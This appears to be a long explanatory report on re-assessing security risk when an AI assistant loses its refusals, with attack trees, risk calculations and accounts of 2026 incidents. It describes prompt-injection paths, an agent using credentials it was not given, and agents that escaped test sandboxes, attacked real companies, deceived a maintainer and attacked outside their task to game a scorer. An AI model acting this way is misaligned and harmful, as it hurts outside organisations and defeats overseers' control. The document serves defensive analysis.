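*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows the same separation within one model, the one that Hugging Face used on its intrusion log. None of 31 publicly known injection attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, and it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building exploits step by step with tools. An analyst with only the first two results would probably have marked path B as blocked.

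None of this shows how removing a model's refusals affects its resistance. Steinberg and Gal (2026) come closest to testing this directly in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*. They fed false safety alerts to a model controlling a simulated household robot and counted how often the robot stopped. The alerts succeeded 13.8% of the time against the original model and 14.5% against a version without its refusals. The rates are nearly the same, but they come from one model, and a request to stop gives a model little to refuse. The experiment therefore resembles path D more than path A. The altered model also stalled or raised false alarms very often when nobody was attacking it, so similar success rates don't mean the two versions behaved alike.

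Training a model to resist injected instructions can also make it more vulnerable. Li and Zhao describe a model that its developers had trained to reject such instructions. When retrieved text asked it to demonstrate a deletion feature on a real user's account, the original model refused, but the trained version complied in 78% of such attacks because the request contained none of the wording it had learned to distrust. They conclude that training cannot make an agent's actions safe.

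In the public contest behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed at least sometimes, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. The differences depended more on model family and training method than on capability. Training can evidently reduce the problem, though a 0.5% success rate is still enough for an attacker who can send thousands of emails.

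The team in this invented example switched model families in addition to losing the refusals, so it can't assume that the replacement model resists injection as well as the hosted one did. Its test put harmful requests inside reported emails, which measures refusal and resistance to injection together. To measure resistance alone, the team should add harmless-looking instructions like the one in path D and count how often each model acts on them.

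### Supposing that the model complies every time

The team now goes back to its attack trees and marks as "possible" every step it had ruled out because the model would refuse. It is simpler to assume 100% compliance while identifying which paths are worth calculating, and to save the replacement model's measured rate of 90% with tools for the calculation. Each path then falls into one of three groups: refusal was the only barrier, one of several barriers, or irrelevant.

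On path A, the mail filter and the model's resistance to injection remain, so refusal was one of several barriers. The same is true of path B, where the code still has to leave an isolated machine. Refusal was irrelevant to path C, because a thief with a working password never asks the model for anything. (If the assistant reads old tickets, the thief could plant instructions in them, but that is a different path and belongs next to A.)

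Path D doesn't change either, because the hosted model had no reason to refuse the request. But the file attributes D's low rating to refusal, so that rating was already wrong. The team has to reassess the path even though the change of model may not have affected its risk.

It then repeats the exercise with resistance switched off as well. The model now obeys anyone whose text it reads, leaving A and D blocked only by the mail filter. Brauchler's test goes further by replacing the model with an attacker. An obedient model needs someone to ask it for something harmful, but an attacker would look for harmful things to do, so the test can also find paths that involve no request.

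### Paths that nobody listed

The hardest attack paths to find are the ones missing from the file, because people in the original review had little reason to write down an attack they expected the model to refuse. The team can look for these systematically by taking each of the assistant's tools, plus the text it writes, and asking what each of four sources of harmful requests could do with it if the model complied.

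Suppliers designed refusals mainly to stop malicious users. Employees can add a note when they report an email, and nothing limits what they write there. In path E, an employee uses the note to ask for a humiliating sexual story about a named colleague. Nobody had listed this as a risk of a phishing tool, and the hosted model would have declined. The supplier's classifiers or account monitoring might also have caught it, but those protections were lost along with the hosted model.

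An outsider using prompt injection has no account and controls only the material that the model reads. A and D are both attacks of this kind. For each tool, the team should think of one request that sounds alarming and one that sounds routine, because stopping each one takes a different ability.

The careless insider in path B is an analyst who has a good reason to want the exploit code and then pastes it into a ticket or copies it to a laptop. The hosted model's refusals obstructed this legitimate work, but they also happened to limit how much dangerous code existed. The replacement model may also produce more of this code for reasons unrelated to refusals. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) compared Google's Gemma 4 31B with a version altered to refuse less. The altered version completed 14.0% of runs on small security tasks,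 against 0.7% for the original, although the runs contained no refusals. It also did better on ordinary coding. In another model family, the altered version did slightly worse than the original.

The last source is the model itself, when it oversteps its task without anyone asking it to. In an example from Van hamme and colleagues, a developer makes a routine request, and the agent writes a database command without the condition limiting which records it changes. The command corrupts customers' bookings. They say analysts should assess such accidents as rigorously as attacks. Overstepping can also be less obvious. Li and Zhao report that leading models often choose a tool with more authority than the job needs, partly because broad tools require fewer details. For instance, a tool limited to one folder requires the folder's name, while one that covers the whole account does not.

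For the invented assistant, this produces path F, in which the assistant cannot open a locked attachment, finds an analyst's login in an old ticket and uses it to continue. It's unclear whether losing refusals makes this more likely. David and Gervais found no unsafe actions, such as attempts to leave the sandbox or reach outside systems, in their runs with Gemma 4 31B. But those runs repeated 30 small, self-contained tasks that probably offered fewer opportunities for such actions than a real ticket queue containing stray credentials.

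The supplier's usage policy is another good source of ideas because it lists what the supplier was trying to prevent. Schneier also advises giving the tree to somebody else to extend, and repeating this over several months if necessary. Even then, the tree won't be complete. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that a tree is limited by the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues of known attacks the analyst consults, although its structure makes it easy to see where a newly discovered technique belongs.

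After this search, the invented team has six paths:

| Path | Source of the request | Barriers other than refusal | Role of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a hidden instruction in a phishing mail gets a password reset | An outsider using prompt injection | The mail filter; the model's resistance to injection | One of several barriers |
| B: exploit code written for an analyst leaves the sandbox | A careless insider | The sandbox's isolation; the analyst's care | One of several barriers |
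| C: an attacker uses a stolen login to the ticket system | None; the attacker doesn't need the model | The ticket system's login checks | Irrelevant |
| D: a hidden instruction requests an ordinary-looking data lookup | An outsider using prompt injection | The mail filter; the model's resistance to injection | Irrelevant, although the file relied on it |
| E: an employee makes abusive material about a colleague | A malicious user | None in the company's own system | The only barrier |
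| F: the assistant, stuck on a task, uses credentials it was not meant to use | The model itself | The model's restraint; any limits on those credentials | Unknown; treated as one of several until tested |

Paths A, B and E depended on refusal, and F may have too. D needs a new rating for a different reason, and C can keep its old rating.

### Mistakes that leave paths open

A review that only involves typing harmful requests into a chat window and noting that the new model answers them would find path E and the first half of B, but it would miss A, D and F, where the harm is in an action. When the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested called a tool in response to a harmful request, 73% to 100% of the calls were unsafe, depending on the model. Classifiers designed for chat have a similar weakness. On a set of attacks that Nguyen and colleagues chose because they often worked, two such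 classifiers reduced the success rate only from 58.2% to about 44%, probably because an injected instruction seldom reads like harmful text.

Another mistake is to stop at the first control that survived the change. Path B still has the sandbox, but the sandbox only confines code while it runs. It doesn't stop an analyst from pasting the same code into a ticket. In their customer-records example, Van hamme and colleagues put the agent's command tool in a sandbox with no network access. This blocked one way of getting the records out, but the agent could still send them by email or hide them in a web address that the developer's chat program would open automatically. The risk stayed at the highest rating. A surviving control closes a branch only if it blocks every alternative at that point in the tree.

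The third mistake is to count controls that rely on the same model as independent. The entry for path A might list the model's safety training, a line in the system prompt forbidding resets requested by mail, and a second step in which the same model reviews its own plan. All three depend on the model, so the team changed all three when it changed the model. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, 1% get past both when the misses are independent, but 10% do when both checks miss the same attacks.

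To catch this, the team can ask whether a single change or attacker's trick would defeat both controls. If so, the two count as one control. The same question applies to the table above. Refusal and resistance to injection are different abilities, but both depend on the model's parameters, which the team changed without testing resistance separately. Until it runs that test, the mail filter is the only barrier on paths A and D that the team can be sure it still has.

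## Recalculating the risk of each path

The invented team knows which paths depended on refusal, but not how much more damage to expect from each. It can estimate this as an expected yearly loss, the average that a path would cost per year over a long period:

Expected yearly loss = attempts per year × the probability of each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded × loss per success

Official guidance uses similar quantities. NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025) describes cyber risks by their likelihood and impact. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) discusses the product threat × vulnerability × consequence, in which vulnerability is the conditional probability that the protections fail. Splitting that probability into steps makes the model's compliance rate a separate figure,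 which the team can change without changing the others.

### Figures for paths A, B and C

All the company's figures are invented. On path A, counting starts when the model reads the email. About 200 emails a year with a hidden instruction to reset a password get past the mail filter and reach the assistant, so this number already allows for the filter and for employees who don't report anything.

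The team calculates the compliance rate using only the test requests that resemble this path, because its overall results with tools (20% and 90%) mix many kinds of harmful action. In the matching tests, the hosted model attempted the reset 5% of the time, and the replacement model attempted it 90% of the time. Both rates reflect the combined effect of refusal and resistance to injection.

At the next step, the team finds a barrier missing from its file. The reset tool passes on any request from the assistant, but the account service behind it runs a permission check that looks for signs of a compromised account. From old logs, the team estimates that the check lets through about 10% of unjustified resets. Nothing stops the assistant from mailing out the new password, so that step has a probability of 1. A hijacked account costs the company $20,000 on average.

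On path B, analysts ask for working exploit code about 10 times a year. The hosted model wrote it in 20% of the matching tests, and the replacement wrote it in 95%. The code has a 2% chance of leaving the sandbox by any route, including an analyst's clipboard, and causes $500,000 of damage if it does. Path C doesn't involve the model, so its expected loss stays at $15,000.

| Path | Attempts per year | Compliance, before and after | Remaining barrier fails | Loss per success | Yearly loss before | Yearly loss after |
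|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.05, 0.90 | 0.10 (permission check) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $360,000 |
| B | 10 | 0.20, 0.95 | 0.02 (sandbox) | $500,000 | $20,000 | $95,000 |
| C | – | Not involved | – | – | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | | | | | $55,000 | $470,000 |

The expected loss on these three paths has risen about 8.5 times. The true total is higher because the calculation leaves out paths D, E and F. Path D needs its own injection test, the team has no compliance rate for path F, and a dollar figure for path E would capture little of the harm to the colleague in the story.

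Leaving out the last factor gives the expected number of successful attacks, which the team can compare with its records. Path A was expected to succeed about once a year with the hosted model, and is now expected to succeed about 18 times a year. If three years of good records show no such hijacking, the old estimate was probably too high, since a true rate of one a year would produce three years without one only about 5% of the time. Path B was expected to succeed once in 25 years, and is now expected to succeed about once in five. The team can't confirm or refute rates that low from the company's own history.

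### Risk achievement worth

Nuclear engineers have a general name for this kind of ratio. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defined the "risk achievement worth" of a plant feature as a measure of its importance in maintaining the present level of risk. The official definition in the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* is the increase in risk if the feature has failed or is always unavailable. Analysts can express the increase as a difference or, more usefully here, as a ratio:

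Risk achievement worth = risk with the feature failed ÷ baseline risk

Strictly, if refusal fails completely, the compliance rate is 1. The total would then be $515,000, which gives refusal a risk achievement worth of about 9.4. The team's figure of 8.5 is slightly lower because the replacement model doesn't comply every time.

When a single path's new risk is divided by its old risk, the number of attempts, the permission check and the loss per success cancel out, leaving 1 divided by the old compliance rate. The ratio is 20 for path A and 5 for path B. It is 1 for path C, which never depended on refusal. The team could have calculated these ratios before it chose a replacement. Vesely and colleagues recommend using this ratio to decide which features most need upkeep. For a refusal, upkeep would mean regular testing.

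The ratio is unstable, though, because it divides by a small number. Suppose the 5% on path A came from 3 resets in 60 tests. The 95% interval for the hosted model's true rate is then about 1% to 14%, so the old yearly loss could have been between about $4,000 and $56,000. Even if the new loss is exactly $360,000, it could be anywhere from about 6 to almost 90 times the old one. A report to management should give the dollar amounts next to the ratio.

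There is also no natural cutoff for a worrying ratio. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, a 2000 letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the NRC, gives an example in which a component counts as highly significant if its ratio exceeds 100, or if its ratio exceeds 2 and a second measure is also high enough. Other applications use other cutoffs, and the committee calls the choice somewhat arbitrary.

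The committee also warns that analysts usually calculate importance for one component at a time, while a decision may affect a group. A group can be important even if no single component in it is. The invented team lost several safeguards at once, and its test compared whole configurations. The ratio of 8.5 therefore measures the combined effect of losing whatever protected the hosted model during the test, and the team shouldn't attribute all of it to the loss of refusal.

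### Barriers that miss the same attacks

The effect of losing one barrier also depends on how many of the attacks it misses would get past the other. Suppose refusal and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both, and losing refusal raises that to 10%, a tenfold increase. But if half the attacks that get past one also get past the other, 5% already succeed, so losing refusal only doubles the number.

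| Overlap between the misses | Attacks that pass both | Attacks that pass after refusal is gone | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 10% | 10 times |
| Half shared | 5% | 10% | 2 times |
| Completely shared | 10% | 10% | None |

The increase is smaller for a system whose barriers share half their misses because that system was already letting through five times as many attacks as its owners would have calculated by multiplying the barriers' miss rates. After the safeguards are removed, it is just as exposed as the system with independent barriers.

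Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two barriers that face the same input. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, both miss

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With both rates at 10%, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*. The half-shared case corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44.

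Correlations of this size do occur. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks that read an agent's proposed actions before the actions run, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. Removing either judge would therefore about double the misses. Replacing one with a judge from another supplier brought no clear benefit.

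The fixed rules' misses overlapped much less with the judges' misses. A set of 174 text patterns missed 13.4% of the actions. Combined with one of the same judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Removing the rules from that pair would raise the miss rate about eightfold. However, Yang's data were too sparse to establish independence, and no attacker was adapting to the rules. The rules also missed 52.9% of cloud-computing actions, which they didn't target.

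A barrier's score on its own can also mislead. When Yang added patterns for cloud systems to the rules, their miss rate fell by a fifth. But when the full set of checks included three judges, it blocked nothing new, because the judges had already been catching those actions.

Correlated failures were a problem before language models existed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a task. The paper also cites evidence that AI models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) concludes that researchers should often prefer a safety technique that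 fails on different occasions from the other techniques, even if it fails more often.

Ideally, the team would measure its barriers together. Alotaibi and Ahmed did this for seven safeguards around one model and compared the result with an estimate built from separate tests. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to show a difference, the estimate understated how many attacks got through the whole stack. It also understated how many harmless requests the stack turned away.

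This matters for path A because the formula uses the chance of passing the permission check *given* that the model complied. The few emails that fooled the hosted model may have come from unusually careful attackers, who also chose accounts that the check was likely to accept. If 30% of those resets passed, the old loss was $60,000. The replacement obeys nearly everyone, including careless attackers, so 10% might still be right for the new total. The loss from path A would then have grown sixfold, from a higher starting figure than the file implied.

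### When attackers notice the change

The calculation so far keeps the number of attempts fixed, but attackers choose where to focus their effort. The National Research Council notes in its report that an intelligent adversary exploits weak points, so the threat changes whenever the defences do. It concludes that analysts can't multiply threat, vulnerability and consequence as if they were independent.

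If more people learn that the assistant now follows hidden instructions, attempts on path A might triple to 600 a year, raising the expected loss to $1.08 million. The estimate for the permission check is also uncertain because the logs contain few unjustified resets, so the team treats anything from 2% to 20% as plausible.

| Assumption for path A | Path A after the change | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
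|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first estimated | $360,000 | $55,000 | $470,000 | 8.5 times |
| Attempts triple after the change | $1,080,000 | $55,000 | $1,190,000 | 21.6 times |
| Permission check passed 2% of the time | $72,000 | $39,000 | $182,000 | 4.7 times |
| Permission check passed 20% of the time | $720,000 | $75,000 | $830,000 | 11.1 times |

The permission check changes the old and new losses on path A by the same factor, so the loss on that path increases 18-fold across the whole range. The check affects the increase in total loss only by changing path A's share of the total. Extra attempts occur only after the safeguards are removed, so they raise both the new loss and its ratio to the old loss.

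### From red-team effort to risk

A compliance rate describes single requests, but a determined attacker can try again after a refusal. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) measure safeguards by how long it takes to get past them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated level. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm.

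The developer's experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the steps towards that harm. A paid red team then tries to get useful answers to them. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer measures some safeguards, such as account bans, separately and adds the time an attacker would lose to them. It then combines the curves and extrapolates them to estimate *E*(*r*), the time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests.

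To turn effort into risk, the experts estimate how long novices are willing to spend on an attempt and how the chance of success grows with that time. They make the second estimate both for an attacker with no AI assistant and for one with an assistant that has no safeguards. If an attacker can put *Q* requests per day to the unprotected assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards stretch this to *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days without changing what the attacker has achieved:

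*p*_protected(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unprotected(*r*/*Q*)

Here *p* is the chance of success after the time in brackets. Suppose a novice will spend ten weeks on an attempt. With an assistant without safeguards, the chance of success is 1% after four weeks and 10% after ten. If evading safeguards takes six of those weeks, the novice has only four left to make progress, so the chance of success is 1%.

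The risk is the number of attempts per year, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over the lengths of time attackers might spend. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the assistant gives the "uplift", the risk that the assistant adds. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the work, presents this as one way to connect safeguard tests to deployment decisions.

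When the evasion time falls to almost nothing, *E*(*r*) drops out of the equation and the protected assistant carries the same risk as the unprotected one. In the example, the chance of success returns to 10%. The uplift is then limited only by the assistant's abilities, and the old red-team results no longer justify a lower estimate.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden loss of safeguards during deployment. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold because attackers still had to work through a long project. The invented team can't count on such a delay, since path A needs only one email, and Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. They also assume in their simulation that attackers make no more attempts after the safeguards fail, which is doubtful for the reason the National Research Council gives. Their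 safety case requires the safeguards to stay in place throughout the deployment, whereas the invented team chose a model without them.

The figures for path B are flawed because they count only one attempt, and an analyst whose request is refused will probably rephrase it. If each try had an independent 20% chance, five tries would succeed 67% of the time, and the expected loss with the old model would have been about $67,000 instead of $20,000. The change of model would then have raised path B's risk by a factor of only 1.4, because refusals mostly delayed analysts by a few minutes.

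### How much error the ranking can survive

One objection is that these numbers are guesses, and multiplying them makes the result look more precise than it is. The National Research Council raised a similar concern about risk analysis in homeland security. It found the threat, vulnerability and consequence framework suitable for breaking risks down and organizing information. But except for natural disasters, it found no method adequate for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether the methods were valid and reliable. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", though they think an uncertain model is generally better than none.

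Uncertainty in the risk estimates may change which path the team should deal with first. In nuclear power, Borgonovo and Smith (2012) report in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth* that allowing for uncertainty noticeably changes rankings based on single best estimates. This weakens the usual argument that the team mainly needs the order of the paths, which may be right even if the amounts are badly wrong.

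In the invented example, the new order is A, B, C. Suppose each estimate of yearly loss has a 90% chance of being within a factor of five of the truth, and the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. The probability is then about 99% that A is worse than C, 91% that B is worse than C, and 83% that A is worse than B. The old ranking, for the hosted model, was close to meaningless, because A and B were tied and each had only about a 58% chance of being worse than C.

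An error in one input can still reverse the order of the top two paths. Path A falls below path B if the permission check lets through less than about 2.6% of unjustified resets, and the team's plausible range starts at 2%. Other errors matter less because they affect several paths equally. For example, paths A and C can both end with a hijacked account, so misjudging the harm from a hijacking would move both in the same direction.

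The ranking also omits paths D, E and F, which have no figures. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes the same problem in analyses of nuclear plants, where leaving out fires or human error distorts the apparent importance of everything else. It recommends showing decision-makers the sensitivity analyses along with the results. Even with a reliable ranking, the team couldn't decide how much to spend on path A without knowing whether the loss is nearer $72,000 or $720,000.

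To narrow that range, the team sends 300 unjustified resets to a test copy of the account service, and 30 get through. The 95% interval for the permission check's failure rate is now about 7% to 14%, which puts path A between roughly $250,000 and $500,000 if the other inputs are right. Even the low end is above the $95,000 estimate for path B. The sandbox's 2% is harder to test because it depends partly on what analysts do with the code afterwards.

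## Incidents in 2026 when models ran with reduced safeguards

Without refusals, the invented team depends mostly on barriers outside the model, such as the permission check and the sandbox. Several real organisations were in the same position in 2026. They turned off some safeguards to measure how well new models could hack, and relied on the test environment to contain the models. Some of the models then attacked real companies. The organisations knew which safeguards they had turned off, but they hadn't checked whether the rest of the system would be enough without them.

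### A hacking test without the usual safeguards

The intruder that Hugging Face was investigating in July 2026 turned out to be a large group of agents running on OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can exploit software flaws. It wanted to find the limit of its models' abilities so that it could design suitable safeguards before a release. Refusals and classifiers make a model look less capable in such tests than it is.

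OpenAI reports that the models ran without three protections it uses in its products: classifiers that block dangerous hacking work, system prompts that tell a model to stay within bounds, and "auto-review", in which another model checks risky tool calls before they run. In its first disclosure, OpenAI also mentioned reduced refusals for cyber tasks but did not explain how it had reduced them.

However, the models still had some safety training. OpenAI invited METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate with the research group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), neither of the two models was "helpful-only", the industry's term for a version that complies with nearly any request. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with the normal safeguards. The other was an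 internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 95% of the agents involved ran on it.

OpenAI relied on isolation in place of the missing safeguards. Each run had its own container (a closed-off computing environment), and separate controls limited the container's network access. The models had no direct internet access in this test, but they could install software packages through an internal service that many runs shared and that could reach the internet.

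OpenAI says it designed these controls to address unauthorised outbound traffic, connections to prohibited destinations, and poor visibility into what each model did on the network. It balanced security against usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. Those concerns fit a program that might stray onto the network, but they leave out a skilled attacker who spends days looking for a way out, even though ExploitGym was meant to test how skilled an attacker the model could be. Brauchler's exercise of replacing the model with a threat actor would have exposed this gap at the design stage.

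The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and a few accounts at other services. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or is limited by the attention of individual human attackers.

### Missed chances to revise the threat model

OpenAI had evidence against its assumptions about six weeks before the intrusion.

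| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did | Assumption now in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have | The leaders who handled the July response did not know the significance of this | The environment keeps models off the internet and apart from one another |
| 27 June | An alert about suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | A model under test works only on its assigned target |
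| 5–6 July | After an outage, signs that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared package service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed a shared credential and blocked the known routes | The shared service is a safe part of the boundary |
| 7 July | No new warning | Resumed the hacking tests | The repairs have restored the isolation |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity involving the service's credentials | Investigated, began stopping ExploitGym, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day | The test has stayed inside OpenAI |

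Agents had internet access again by 8 July, the day after the restart. The main intrusion into Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected it about six days after it ended. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July helped, but they addressed only the routes that agents had already used and left other branches of the attack tree open. OpenAI then put models with the same reduced safeguards back into an environment that still included the shared service, although it had the evidence to conclude that these models would look for another way out.

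This is easier to see in hindsight. A hacking test produces alarming network traffic by design, so the staff who saw the June alert may have struggled to tell misconduct from the exercise. The warnings also reached different people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that nobody yet understood the broader implications when the tests resumed, and the company concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

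Closer monitoring would probably have helped as well. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of some models, but mainly those its staff used for coding rather than those in research tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

### What the hundredfold reduction shows

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. The company compared the simple, generic prompts it uses for research models with a production system prompt and harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The production versions could reduce the tendency to attack by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI's report attributes this reduction to the ChatGPT setup in one passage and to the setup for Codex, the company's coding agent, in another.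 OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of runs.

The result suggests that the default system prompt and tooling can matter a great deal even when the model's parameters stay the same, which fits Cartagena and Teixeira's results for GPT-5.2 under different system prompts. OpenAI also may not have needed to remove every layer. Classifiers that block exploit work would have interfered with the measurement, but an instruction to attack only the assigned target might not have lowered the score for attacking that target. OpenAI hasn't reported whether it would.

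But the test changed the prompt and the harness together, so it can't show how much either contributed. It also can't show what full refusals or classifiers would have added. A relative reduction alone can't establish that the risk was acceptable, because even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when a test is very large. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Dividing 700 by 100 leaves seven, and a single successful agent could have been enough. The real number might have been lower, because many agents joined after others had made progress.

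OpenAI has less direct evidence about the other missing layers. It ran auto-review on records of some of the runs and found that the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. A replay can't show whether a live model would have responded to a block by trying something else. OpenAI also says its production classifiers would have flagged the models' high-risk output. METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though it did not investigate this. The classifiers would presumably also have blocked much of the ExploitGym test itself, which is partly how they would have prevented the incident.

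### An internet connection that testers left open on purpose

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident later the same month. It was testing seven models on simulated company networks with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

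The mistake was an old risk decision by AISI, which had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier generations of models and admits that it didn't revisit the judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. No model broke out of AISI's sandbox, and the agents didn't attack the institute's own systems. A threat model can go out of date even if the safeguards stay the same, because a more capable model can do more with the same access.

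AISI had also relied on the models' restraint. According to OpenAI's (2026) account of the incident, the prompt named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not, but it didn't explain what they were allowed to do on the internet. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for this kind of test, so it was general security monitoring that caught the behaviour.

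### Tests that were supposed to have no internet access

Irregular, a company that runs hacking tests for AI developers, told OpenAI's models during its tests that they had no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the connection open, so the models could get online without escaping from anything. The made-up target in one test happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that website. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation.

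Anthropic found the same mistake in tests that Irregular had built for Claude models. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 old test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. The false assumption had therefore lasted through about half a year of testing.

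All four prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and none specified which systems it was allowed to attack. The developer and the tester had misunderstood each other about the internet connection, and neither noticed until the review in July. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its own security but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

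Anthropic now asks its partners to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If the isolation fails, an instruction still applies, but a claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat a real system as part of the exercise.

| Test | Safeguards missing or reduced | What the operator relied on | What went wrong |
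|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Classifiers, production prompts, auto-review and some cyber refusals | Isolation, with a shared package service | The models broke through it |
| AISI's simulated networks | Classifiers | The models' restraint on an open internet connection | Some agents acted against outsiders |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models | Unspecified safeguards | No internet access | The connection was open |
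| Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models | Classifiers and monitoring for misuse | No internet access | The connection was open |

### How the models behaved once they were online

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because Claude kept referring to the internet as simulated in its written reasoning. In September, Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

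To test this, Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. Stronger hints that those systems were real barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped on its own after realising that its target was real, but it continued in most of the repeated runs, so the original outcome may have been luck.

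In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to real systems.

METR found that the agents in OpenAI's test recognised the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task but joined in anyway, mainly to learn how to fool the program that scored their answers. Impossible tasks made this more likely. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

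METR's account also has limits. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and looked at events only up to 13 July. The records were too long for people to read in that time, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. METR found that this model often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, which may have made the agents look better than they were.

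### Why missing refusals were probably not the main cause

A refusal is most useful when somebody asks for something harmful. The testers asked these models to hack inside a test, and nobody asked them to attack Hugging Face or the other outsiders. A model that refused would have ended the test before it could go wrong. The harm came when the models moved from the assigned target to somebody else's system, where the relevant protection was the restraint to leave that system alone.

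Anthropic's incidents are the best evidence for this view. The Claude models in the July disclosure still had their safety training, including any refusals it produced, and they attacked real organisations anyway. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

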